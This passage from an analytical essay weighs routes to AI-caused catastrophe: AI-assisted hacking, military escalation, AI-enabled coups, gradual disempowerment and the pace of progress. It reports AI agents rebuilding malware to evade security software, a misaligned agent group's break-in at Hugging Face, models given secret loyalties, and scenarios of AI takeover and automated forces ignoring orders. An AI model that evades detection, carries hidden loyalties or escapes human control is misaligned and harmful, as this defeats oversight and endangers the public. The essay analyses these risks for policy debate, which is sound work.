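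Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) provides more direct evidence of AI helping attackers. It describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, suspected Russian spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. When security software recognised their malicious programs, AI agents rebuilt the programs until it no longer recognised them. In another, criminals used AI agents to do nearly all of the work of breaking into a software provider and taking data belonging to about 200 of its customers.

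Anthropic thinks AI has largely removed the advantage in labour and tools that states used to have over individual hackers. Lone operators now run campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. In the calculation, the share able to act has therefore gone up. But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it can't observe what the same attackers would have achieved without AI. None of the attacks used Anthropic's most capable models.

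Some of the thefts Anthropic describes were very large. Criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records, and posted it on a public website to pressure the company into paying a ransom. At an airline, they got into systems that held tens of millions of passenger records.

Theft on this scale is very far from a global catastrophe. Stolen money changes hands, and people can usually restore or replace damaged data. To kill as many people as a severe pandemic, an attack would have to stop essential services such as power, water and food distribution in many countries at once, and keep them stopped for weeks or months while engineers worked to restore them. Countries' systems differ, so an attack that works in one may fail in another. Physical damage to equipment that takes a long time to replace would be much more dangerous than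 an outage that ends when somebody restarts the computers.

The motive for mass harm is also less common than the motive for ordinary hacking. Criminals want victims who can pay, and spies want access that lasts. A government might want to cripple an enemy, but it would risk retaliation and damage to systems that its own economy uses. One group in Anthropic's report claimed it could remotely control electric car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers. Even if the claim was true, interfering with chargers is far short of causing a long blackout across a continent.

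A cyber attack alone seems unlikely to cause an existential catastrophe, because survivors could repair the damaged equipment or manage without it. The plausible worst case is therefore a global catastrophe, though a much less likely one than a pandemic. An attack on military systems might be more dangerous, since it could start a war.

### War at machine speed

Military AI fits the calculation less well, because the people who use it usually want to deter or defeat an enemy, not to cause a catastrophe. But it could lead them into a much larger war than anyone wanted. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that automated forces could turn an accident into a conflict before people have time to intervene. Competition makes this harder to avoid, since a military that waits for human approval may lose to one that doesn't.

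They use the Cuban Missile Crisis to show how much can depend on one person having time to object. In October 1962, American warships dropped depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface. Its crew had no radio contact and didn't know whether a world war had begun. The captain and the political officer agreed to fire a nuclear torpedo, and on any other Soviet submarine in those waters their agreement would have been enough. By chance, the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, was on board, and he persuaded the captain to wait for orders.

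Narrow AI could remove such opportunities. A system that picks targets in seconds lets one side strike faster, so the other side has less time to work out whether an attack was deliberate. AI that is good at locating hidden missiles or submarines could make their owner afraid of losing them and more willing to use them first. Neither system needs to understand politics or have goals of its own.

In early warning, more accurate AI could increase the danger. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a warning system gives one false alarm every 20 years and officers recognise 99 out of 100 false alarms. A false alarm then leads to a mistaken launch about once in 2,000 years. A new AI system is ten times as accurate, so it gives one false alarm every 200 years. But the officers trust it and have less time to check, so they catch only half of its errors. The risk is now five times as high, with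 a mistaken launch about once in 400 years. If the officers stayed as careful as before, the new system would reduce the risk.

Wargames provide some evidence about what happens when AI makes the decisions. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put language models in charge of eight imaginary countries. All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and, in rare cases, used nuclear weapons.

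The study is a good reason not to put a chatbot in charge of an arsenal, but it is only weak evidence about real wars. The models date from 2023 and may have responded as if the exercise were fiction. The study had no human players, so it can't show whether officials in the same position would have done better. Governments are more likely to use AI to advise commanders or filter data than to replace a head of state. How much people defer to such advice in a crisis, when it is urgent and possibly wrong, probably matters more than how a model plays alone.

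The plausible worst case is a nuclear war, which would be a global catastrophe. AI that speeds up escalation makes such a war more likely but doesn't make the weapons more destructive, so Thorstad's doubt that nuclear weapons could end humanity's prospects still applies. Two evenly matched countries with fast, unreliable AI systems could be more dangerous than one country with a clear lead, so the danger doesn't depend on one country having much better AI than another.

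### Seizing power without needing people

A coup usually needs many soldiers to follow the plotters' orders and many officials to keep the government running, and it fails if enough of them refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that AI could remove this obstacle by doing the work of the people who might refuse.

The number of people a coup needs strongly affects whether it stays secret. If it needs 1,000 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of exposing it, the chance that nobody does is about 1 in 23,000. If AI does most of the work and only 50 people have to know, the chance is about 60%. Real conspirators influence one another, so their decisions are not independent, but a plot that needs fewer people is still much harder to stop.

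Davidson and colleagues identify three features of advanced AI that would make coups easier. The first is that AI systems could be loyal to one leader. A president might replace soldiers and civil servants who might have obeyed the law with AI that obeys the president personally. The second is that developers could give AI secret loyalties that are hard to detect. An army might buy a system that seemed ordinary and find out too late that it served someone else. The third is that only a few people might have access to AI with abilities that could help them take power.

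According to Forethought's *AI-enabled coups*, the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of top AI companies, and even established democracies are at risk. The problem differs from terrorism because very few people are in a position to attempt such a coup, and those who are may already control an army or the most capable AI in the world.

The argument also requires far more capable AI than a terrorist would need. Davidson and colleagues focus on systems that surpass top human experts in areas critical for seizing power, such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Such systems might fall short of superintelligence. But replacing an army would require large numbers of robots or autonomous weapons, and replacing a civil service would require AI that is reliable at a very wide range of jobs. The models of late 2026 can't do this, though ordinary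 research could eventually produce models that can.

### Which coups need a large lead

*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) sets out three forms that Davidson says an AI-enabled seizure of power could take. In a military coup, the plotters take over existing armed forces. In what he calls autocratisation, an elected leader uses AI to dismantle the checks on their power. In the third, a private group builds its own AI-controlled force.

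A government already in office doesn't need a lead in AI to become more autocratic. It can use the same models as everyone else to watch its opponents, produce propaganda and do the work of officials who resign in protest. Less ambitious versions already exist. CBS News reports that Anthropic found three accounts, aligned with a Chinese municipal security service, that used its models for surveillance and the repression of activists abroad. In some of the surveillance cases, AI did work that would otherwise have taken a team of engineers.

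A military coup doesn't require an AI lead over other countries either. If a country has automated much of its army, whoever controls the AI has a huge advantage over unarmed citizens, even if foreign armies have equally good systems. The risk depends on whether the systems obey one person or refuse unlawful orders, and whether anyone independent can check this.

Secret loyalties fall somewhere in between. The plotters don't have to be ahead of every rival, but they have to supply AI that important institutions depend on, and inspectors must miss the hidden instructions. Inspectors with AI as good as the developer's would have a better chance of finding them, but a developer several generations ahead could more easily build in a loyalty that nobody else can detect.

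A private group that wants to defeat a state's army would need a large lead in AI. It would start with fewer weapons and factories than the government, so it would be outmatched if both sides had equally good AI. Exclusive access to a secret system also matters much more if that system is far ahead of public ones. A few executives would gain little from keeping a slightly better model to themselves. An intelligence explosion is the most obvious way for a group to get a large lead. Without one, the group would need another way to get ahead, such as buying most of the world's advanced chips.

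All of these plots also depend on AI that does what the plotters want. A leader who replaces an army with misaligned AI gives the AI an opportunity to take power instead, with no human soldiers left to stop it.

A coup in one country is not an existential catastrophe, and not necessarily a global one, because other countries could resist the regime or outlast it. Hendrycks and colleagues count a permanent dystopian society as an existential catastrophe, but this would require a regime that lasts indefinitely and has no free rivals. AI could help a regime last. Dictatorships have often fallen when soldiers refused to fire on crowds or when a ruler died without a secure successor. An army of AI systems would not refuse such orders unless someone had designed it to, and it could keep enforcing a ruler's wishes after the ruler's death.

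The second requirement is harder to meet. The regime would have to dominate the other major powers, which probably takes a decisive strategic advantage, or most of them would have to become similar dictatorships independently. Without a large lead, the worst case is therefore likely to be one or more very durable tyrannies, which could cause a global catastrophe through war or mass killing. A large lead would make permanent rule over the whole world plausible. Of the ways people might use AI for mass harm, seizing power has the clearest path to an existential catastrophe, but its worst version also depends the most on an advantage that an intelligence explosion could provide.

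## Slow loss of human control and compounding failures

Many smaller changes that nobody would recognise as a catastrophe at the time could permanently harm humanity without a coup or AI takeover. AI might damage society in several ways at once, until an ordinary shock could make it collapse. Or society might keep working well while people slowly lose influence over it, because the economy and the state no longer depend on them.

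Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls a risk decisive if it comes from an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing control. The paper calls a risk accumulative if smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from. Most writers on AI catastrophe have meant the decisive kind. Ord, for example, wrote in 2020 that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Kasirzadeh compares accumulative risk to climate change, in which each emission does almost no harm but the total may do irreversible damage.

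### How damage builds up

Kasirzadeh explains the collapse using systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, such as an error in an AI model whose output other programs use. It spreads to connected parts and may grow as it does, as when one failed power station overloads the next. Beyond some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

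Earlier harms matter because they weaken the protections that would have contained a later shock. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shock becomes a collapse only if three protections all fail: spare equipment, public money for repairs, and people's willingness to follow official advice. If each has an independent 10% chance of failing, all three fail in one shock out of 1,000. If years of cyber attacks, unemployment and disinformation raise each chance to 50%, all three fail in one shock out of eight, so a shock of the same size is 125 times as likely to cause a collapse.

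Kasirzadeh's scenario is set in 2040, when AI assistants and agents run much of daily life and even refrigerators exchange data. Convincing fakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and people can't be sure that a message from a friend is genuine. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Both democracies and dictatorships watch their citizens, who censor themselves. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a plan for a universal basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to fund it. The world economy has split into American and Chinese blocs.

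Then an AI-driven cyber attack hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts stop essential services and leave billions of people without power. Financial markets, which AI had already made unstable, collapse. Riots break out, and distrust from years of disinformation makes it harder to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks also start to fail. Governments are too busy at home to coordinate a response, regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and civilisation may never recover.

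The trigger in this story, simultaneous blackouts on three continents, is a weak point. Kasirzadeh's theory is that a modest shock can bring down a weakened society, but these blackouts would be an emergency even for a healthy one.

It is also unclear why the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects, and replies that the modern world is much more tightly connected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region disrupted economies everywhere. Tighter connections are a good reason to expect damage to spread, but they don't explain why survivors could not rebuild, and the world did recover from COVID-19. The scenario gives much better support to a weaker version of the idea, which Kasirzadeh also mentions, in which the accumulated harm is catastrophic but not existential.

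### Institutions that stop needing people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a loss of control that could happen during an economic boom. It observes that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human work and thought, so they tend to fail if they treat people too badly. This dependence is easy to overlook because every society has had it. AI that replaced people would remove it and would also weaken deliberate steering.

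About 60% of US national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money, and most buyers can pay for it because they do useful work too. If AI does the work more cheaply, people stop earning wages. Companies that insist on human decisions lose business to competitors that let AI decide. People stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which makes replacing human workers even more attractive.

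Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment, relative and absolute. In relative disempowerment, people live well while most economic activity serves other purposes. Suppose people's total income is 60 in an economy of 100, and AI makes the economy twenty times as large while doubling their income. They now receive 120 out of 2,000, so their share has fallen from 60% to 6%. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs. This could happen in the same example if AI companies' demand for land and energy tripled the price of both, because people could then afford only two-thirds as much of them as before.

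States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and they expanded schooling and political rights partly to get skilled workers and motivated armies. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state funded by taxes on AI companies to one funded by oil, which has less reason to listen to its citizens. Oil doesn't always have this effect. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it has remained one. AI could also do the work of police and soldiers who might otherwise refuse orders, and AI-written laws might become too complicated for people to understand or challenge. These changes could happen without anyone planning a coup.

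Culture has depended on people to spread it. A useful recipe or a good way of settling disputes helps the community that adopts it, while a belief that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. That limit would no longer apply if AI systems created ideas, passed them on and made up much of the audience. Kulveit and colleagues give an early example that did little harm. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality called Sydney. News stories about Sydney became training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now produce the same personality in other companies' models. This part of the argument is the hardest to assess because culture also shapes what people want, which makes it difficult to tell when a culture has stopped serving them.

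### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections through which these systems might keep one another in check can also spread the damage. Governments regulate companies and voters can replace governments, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend the money on lobbying and advertising. If that wins them looser rules, they replace more workers and have more to spend, while the workers have less. Tobacco companies used their wealth in the same way for decades to influence both laws and attitudes.

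Repairing one system can also put more strain on another. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the economic route as a chain in which AI becomes capable, its use spreads, people lose their jobs, and they can no longer afford to survive. An income that doesn't depend on work would prevent the last step. But people would then depend on the state for their living at a time when it no longer needed their taxes, and they would be safe only as long as the government kept supporting them.

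Kulveit and colleagues think disempowerment could end in human extinction. They quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 put the chance of extinction after a gradual handover to AI at 50%. In his account, automated industries become able to sustain one another without people, who then die out through pollution, loss of resources or war. His figure is a personal judgment, and most of this argument isn't quantified.

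### Getting what can be measured

Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes a related decline. AI learns by trying many approaches and keeping those that score well, so it is best at goals that people can measure quickly. For example, it is easier to train a system to persuade Bob to vote for Alice than to help him work out whether he should, and easier to reduce reported crimes than actual crimes.

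At first, people notice and correct a measure that goes wrong. If the police reduce complaints by discouraging people from complaining, the government can measure something else. As society becomes more complicated, people need AI to find the problems and design the corrections, and this AI also works towards something measurable. Eventually companies report profits made by manipulating customers, and investors have advisers who only make them feel influential. Many people sense that something is wrong, but there is no clear moment when everyone agrees. A country that slows down falls behind economically and militarily.

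Christiano assumes that developers have failed to make AI pursue what people intend. Kulveit and colleagues think people could lose control even if every system did what its user asked, because each company and government would have its own reasons to replace people with AI. Solving alignment would therefore remove much of the problem Christiano describes, but not the one Kulveit and colleagues describe.

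People can often spot a bad measure. The mathematician George Dantzig, who invented a standard optimization method, once used a computer to plan his diet. The resulting plan included 500 gallons of vinegar, so he took vinegar off the list. But checking a daily menu is much easier than telling whether a news service is leaving its readers better informed or only more satisfied, especially if they rely on AI to find out.

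Christiano thought fast progress would make the decline worse, but he was worried even if it took several years. He also thought the decline could end with many AI systems suddenly failing at once.

### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. model feedback that makes the danger grow but not feedback that holds it back, such as people's resistance to a technology that threatens them. The societies they describe slide towards disaster without effective opposition, whereas real ones have unions, protest movements and politicians looking for a popular cause. Governments eventually restricted tobacco despite the industry's money, but only after smoking had killed a great many people.

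Kulveit and colleagues expect some resistance but think competition would defeat it. If one country limits AI and its rival doesn't, the rival may become richer and stronger. This is a serious problem for a country acting alone, but less so for a group of countries large enough to set the rules for everyone else. Jedlička adds that the expectation of powerful AI could itself cause major social conflict. Resistance might therefore prevent disempowerment or lead to a different kind of disaster.

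People might also stay in charge because they own the AI. Someone with shares in an AI company gets richer as it grows, whether or not they have a job. Kulveit and colleagues cite the writer Beren Millidge, who points out that English landowners lost power to entrepreneurs during the Industrial Revolution even though they began with most of the wealth. But the landowners mostly stayed rich, so their example fits relative disempowerment much better than absolute disempowerment. Also, many people own no shares, and owners who can't understand what their company does may have only legal control of it.

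The right to vote doesn't depend on work either. Retired people do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies try hard not to upset them, which is good evidence that people can keep political influence after they stop being economically useful. But retired people live in states that still need human workers, officials and soldiers, most of whom expect to grow old themselves. No government has yet been able to do without all of these people, so we don't know whether elections would still constrain one that could.

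Whether people could reverse the damage depends partly on how much of the work AI does. A country in which AI does a tenth of the work could switch it off and suffer a deep recession, but if AI does nine-tenths, switching it off might cause a famine. Reversal also depends on who controls the weapons, because it is hard to see why disempowerment would have to be permanent without a loss of military control. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that their automated forces ignore it. A reader commenting on his essay argued that even the scenarios people picture as peaceful involve robot armies, because by then every army that mattered would consist of robots.

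Some critics might object to calling a future in which people are rich and comfortable "existential", since most people today have almost no influence over where civilisation is going and don't regard their lives as a catastrophe. But other people have that influence now, and a new generation can change direction. If humanity as a whole lost it permanently, that would fit the usual definition of an existential catastrophe, provided that control over the future is a large part of what makes the future valuable. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that he draws no sharp line and thinks about the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost. On that measure, the certain loss of a tenth of humanity's potential is as bad as a 10% chance of extinction. This avoids the argument about the label but doesn't settle how much potential a comfortable, powerless humanity would have lost.

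### The case that society will cope

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for expecting institutions to adapt. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in control. A new AI model has little effect until somebody turns it into a product and organisations change how they work. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after the first power station opened, because factory owners had to redesign whole buildings and retrain workers to benefit from it.

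AI adoption is even slower where mistakes have serious consequences. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of real cases. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies that lose control of their AI to lose customers, and more and more jobs to consist of supervising AI. They think this argument holds however fast AI research goes, so even an intelligence explosion would not transform the economy overnight.

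They also give examples of successful correction, such as the "circuit breakers" that regulators introduced after automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010. These halt trading when prices move too fast. Jedlička finds this kind of restraining feedback missing from the gradual scenarios. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI could worsen inequality, surveillance and distrust, and consider these dangers extremely serious but "unlikely to be existential". They also note that Kasirzadeh's scenario relies heavily on attackers.

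Parts of their essay support the other side. They accept that if a person has to approve every AI decision, the approval usually becomes a formality or a less careful competitor wins. They prefer audits, monitoring and automatic limits, which might keep AI safe without keeping many people employed or influential. They also concede that regulators have been slow to act on social media because it is hard to prove which harms it causes. A gradual loss of human influence would be much more like those harms than like a car crash, where the cause is usually easier to identify.

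Slow adoption also affects the two routes differently. It would delay gradual disempowerment, which can't happen until organisations have replaced most of their people, but a delay of several decades would not prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what will come after the world they describe. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to their essay, argues that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, and stresses how much superintelligent AI could change.

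Slow adoption offers little protection against attackers because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. Their answer is resilience, which means making society better at withstanding and repairing harm. Companies responded to early internet worms with better software updates and rewards for people who reported flaws, while computers remained available to everyone. The same approach would make the collapse Kasirzadeh describes less likely, since it strengthens the protections that accumulated damage weakens. But Narayanan and Kapoor admit that governments have invested too little in resilience, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended. Their case shows that resilience can work, but society may not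 build enough of it in time.

### What the evidence says so far

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring, among other things, the shares of GDP that go to human labour and to AI, the fraction of major business decisions that AI makes, how much money AI spends without supervision, and how complicated laws become. They don't know at what level any of these would become dangerous.

The figures on jobs mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. In May 2026 they cited the journalist Derek Thompson, who found that American economic growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in some jobs that had seemed easy to automate. But national totals can hide losses for particular groups, such as young people looking for a first job.

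Wages could also rise in the early stage of disempowerment. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over some tasks, because people become more productive at the rest, then collapse shortly before automation is complete. So although rising wages are good evidence that AI has not yet replaced most work, they are weak evidence that it never will.

Widespread use is a poor measure of dependence too. Stanford University's 2026 AI Index puts adoption at 88% and student use at more than 80%, according to Mint's *The AI World Order, and India's place in it*. But in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used generative AI, it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since then. A better test would be to take AI away and see whether people could still do the work.

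The Index also found that AI agents failed about one task in three, and that robots succeeded at only 12% of household tasks. Agents have improved quickly since then, but an economy that no longer needs people would also require machines that can cook, build and repair things. In a 2026 Persuasion interview, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected AI's main effects to take decades.

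Delegation has gone much faster inside AI companies. Anthropic's handover of research tasks to its models in 2026 shows that an organisation can delegate skilled work within months, although AI companies know the tools unusually well and have strong reasons to use them. Programmers at such companies have kept their jobs while AI writes most of the code. Narayanan and Kapoor, in *At a glance*, list a June 2026 essay arguing that AI won't replace software engineers. If they are right, programmers will keep their pay and authority as they move from writing code to supervising it. Kulveit and colleagues' argument implies instead that supervision will gradually become a formality, and that companies that drop it will do better.

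One disappointing or impressive model would not settle the question. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had moved towards their view after GPT-5's disappointing release might have misunderstood that view. Stronger evidence for disempowerment would be a fall in labour's share of income that lasted for years while the economy grew, along with governments becoming less responsive to voters as they came to rely on taxes from AI. Evidence against it would be an industry in which AI could do nearly everything but people still made the important decisions without losing business.

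### How capable the AI would have to be

| Route | What AI has to be able to do | Worst plausible result |
|---|---|---|
| Accumulating damage | Help attackers, produce convincing fakes and automate some jobs | Global catastrophe |
| Pursuit of measurable goals | Beat people at reaching measurable targets in much of business and government | Permanent loss of human control |
| Gradual disempowerment | Do most human work, including physical and military work, more cheaply than people | Permanent loss of human control, possibly extinction |

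Accumulating damage requires the least capable AI. Narrow systems could cause much of it, and the models of late 2026 can already do some of what Kasirzadeh describes, though they are far from able to eliminate 40% of jobs. The decline Christiano describes requires AI that people can no longer check or correct by themselves. Today's systems aren't that capable in most areas, but the AI wouldn't have to be better than people at everything.

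Gradual disempowerment requires a wider range of AI capabilities than the other scenarios, because AI that could replace only office workers would leave states dependent on soldiers, builders and nurses, who could still strike or refuse orders. But the AI would not have to be superintelligent. It could replace workers by doing their jobs equally well at a tenth of the cost.

Companies would probably also use such AI for AI research, so recursive self-improvement would be likely to start before people were completely disempowered. But people would lose their influence because employers and governments no longer needed them, and that could happen even if each round of research brought smaller gains than the last. A government with robot soldiers would not need human ones even if AI stopped improving at about human ability.

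## What the speed of progress changes

An intelligence explosion could greatly raise the risk of catastrophe without being the only source of it. Write *C* for a catastrophe that AI causes in the next few decades, and *E* for an intelligence explosion in the same period. Then

P(*C*) = P(*E*) × P(*C* | *E*) + P(not *E*) × P(*C* | not *E*)

The necessity claim, applied to explosions, is that P(*C* | not *E*), the risk of catastrophe without an explosion, is close to zero. Critics of the singularity hypothesis mostly argue instead that P(*E*), the probability of an explosion, is low. If they are right, the overall risk of catastrophe still depends on P(*C* | not *E*), as these invented values show.

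| Chance of an explosion | Risk with an explosion | Risk without one | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| 5% | 30% | 5% | about 6% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.1% | about 6.1% |
| 5% | 30% | 0.1% | about 1.6% |

In the first row, 4 of the 10 percentage points of risk involve no explosion. Making an explosion much less likely lowers the total to about 6%, and most of the remaining risk involves no explosion. In the last two rows, the same change removes about three-quarters of the risk.

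The drop is about 4 percentage points in the first pair of rows and 4.5 in the second. People who disagree about the necessity claim can therefore agree that preventing an explosion is worth a lot. They disagree mainly about how much danger would remain afterwards.

The right value for P(*C* | not *E*) probably depends on the size of the catastrophe. For a global catastrophe, 0.1% over several decades looks too low, because a pandemic or a war could happen with AI not much more capable than today's. For an existential catastrophe, Thorstad's doubts about AI with ordinary powers support a lower value.

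The remaining risk also depends on why no intelligence explosion happens. If scarce chips hold progress back, companies may go on deploying AI as carelessly as before. If governments deliberately prevent an explosion, they will probably take other precautions too, which should lower the risk.

### Ten times faster, with no singularity

Ord describes a case that is easy to overlook in debates about a singularity, in which AI speeds up progress by a constant factor. Let *A*(*t*) be the level that AI would reach after *t* years of research by people alone. Suppose that AI's help changes this to *A*(10*t*), so that one year brings as much progress as ten years would have without it. If capability used to double every year, it now doubles about every five weeks, and that interval never gets shorter.

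This is an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense, since it fits two years of progress into about ten weeks, but it isn't the accelerating growth that the singularity hypothesis predicts. Ord thinks it would still bring many of the same dangers, because AI would advance much faster than safety research, companies' deliberations and society's ability to respond. The table shows how many years of progress, at the human-only pace, would happen while people did two slow jobs.

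| Pace of AI progress | During three months of safety tests | During the two years it takes to pass a law |
|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 3 months | 2 years |
| Twice as fast | 6 months | 4 years |
| Ten times as fast | 2.5 years | 20 years |

At the tenfold pace, a company releasing a new model every six months would put five years of progress into each one. Ord points out that such large jumps would remove the chance to learn from harm that intermediate models might do. AI could also speed up some safety tests, which would shrink the gap, but it could do less to shorten the time people need to debate a law.

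Disproving the singularity hypothesis might therefore lower the risk less than it seems. Suppose that the 20% chance of an explosion in the first example consists of a 10% chance of runaway growth, with a 40% risk of catastrophe, and a 10% chance of a constant tenfold speed-up, with a 20% risk. The total risk of catastrophe is still 10%. Now suppose someone proves that runaway growth is impossible. If its 10% probability shifts to no explosion, the total falls to 6.5%. If it shifts to a tenfold speed-up, the total falls only to 8%. Many arguments against runaway growth, such as the one from minimum training times, make the second outcome more likely than the first, because they imply a limit on how far research can accelerate but don't imply that it will stay slow.

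### What slower progress buys

Extra time is useful only if people can do something with it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks slowing AI down made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he compares studying the models of that time for signs of dangerous behaviour to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyber attacks, so researchers can learn from them. Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it to improve alignment.

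People had time to study the failure that led to the break-in at Hugging Face. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If progress were ten times faster than he assumes, those agents could arrive in three to five weeks. METR published its investigation of the break-in about five weeks after OpenAI disclosed it. At that speed, the more capable agents might have been at work before anyone outside OpenAI had a full account of the weaker ones.

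Defences also take time to build. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, after the break-in, Sam Altman said companies might have to pace AI development so that society could "harden" against new capabilities. Some hardening, such as fixing a software flaw, is quick. But Chan and colleagues note that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years, so work that begins after the dangerous AI arrives would come too late.

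Slower progress also makes it more likely that several companies have AI of similar ability, so that defenders can use systems about as good as the attackers'.

### What slower progress may cost

The most obvious drawback of a slowdown is that benefits arrive later. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If medical research were delayed by two years, some people who are ill now could die as a result, and anyone who proposes a slowdown has to weigh those deaths against a reduction in risk that nobody can measure well.

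Slower progress could also increase some risks. A misaligned system's chance of taking over depends mostly on how capable it is and how well people have prepared, so reaching a dangerous level of capability later generally reduces that risk. But the risk of misuse builds up for as long as attackers have dangerous tools that defenders can't counter. If the chance of a catastrophic attack is 0.5% a year, the total risk is about 5% over ten years and 14% over thirty. Developing good defences sooner could therefore be safer than spending a long time at the same level of danger. But if people used the time to halve the yearly chance, the thirty-year risk would be about 7%.

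More groups would probably also have dangerous tools during that period. When the leading companies slow down, others can catch up, and the competition that stops one system from dominating gives more people access to powerful AI. A terrorist could do harm with any model that is good enough, even if it isn't the best available.

Slower progress could also make society more dependent on AI. In a very fast intelligence explosion, AI might improve more quickly than hospitals, banks and armies could adopt it. A slower pace would give them time to reorganise around systems that are useful but not trustworthy. A misaligned model that appeared later might then start with access to far more accounts and machines. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe requires this kind of widespread adoption, so a slowdown that prevented a sudden takeover could still lead to a gradual loss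 of control.

Many Americans worry most about losing their lead to China. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese AI is six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if its developers couldn't follow American ones closely. Chinese developers learn from American models' outputs, published ideas and techniques that others have already shown to work. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to learn from.

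ChinaTalk concludes that restricting American companies' computing power or their use of AI in research would shrink their lead over Chinese developers but probably not eliminate it. Waiting longer to release finished models might not reduce the lead at all, and might even widen it. These conclusions depend on how much Chinese developers rely on following American ones, which is hard to measure. They also apply only to moderate slowdowns, because a pause of several years would outlast any lead of this size.

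### Separate thresholds for separate dangers

AI companies already treat an intelligence explosion as one danger among several. Safety frameworks such as OpenAI's set separate thresholds for dangerous abilities in biology, hacking and automated AI research. A model can therefore require stronger safeguards because it could help someone make a virus, even if it can't help build its successor.

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI assistance that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the company's statements about this threshold. Anthropic first told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November 2026 it said it had met it, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than on observations of current ones. A day earlier, it had judged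 that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain.

Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading. METR's best guess is that AI help multiplied Anthropic's pace by about 1.7, which is also just short of a doubling. Acting on a forecast makes sense, since a company that waited for proof of rapid acceleration would have little time left to respond. But because the announcement rests on a forecast, it is not evidence that an explosion has started.

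According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants a law requiring government agencies or licensed outsiders to test the leading models for risks in biology, cybersecurity, national security and loss of control. Regulators could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A separate rule would limit how quickly companies could use new models to build better ones.

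### The pacing letter and the proposals that followed

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories wanted governments to prepare the means to slow development in case it became necessary, as Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

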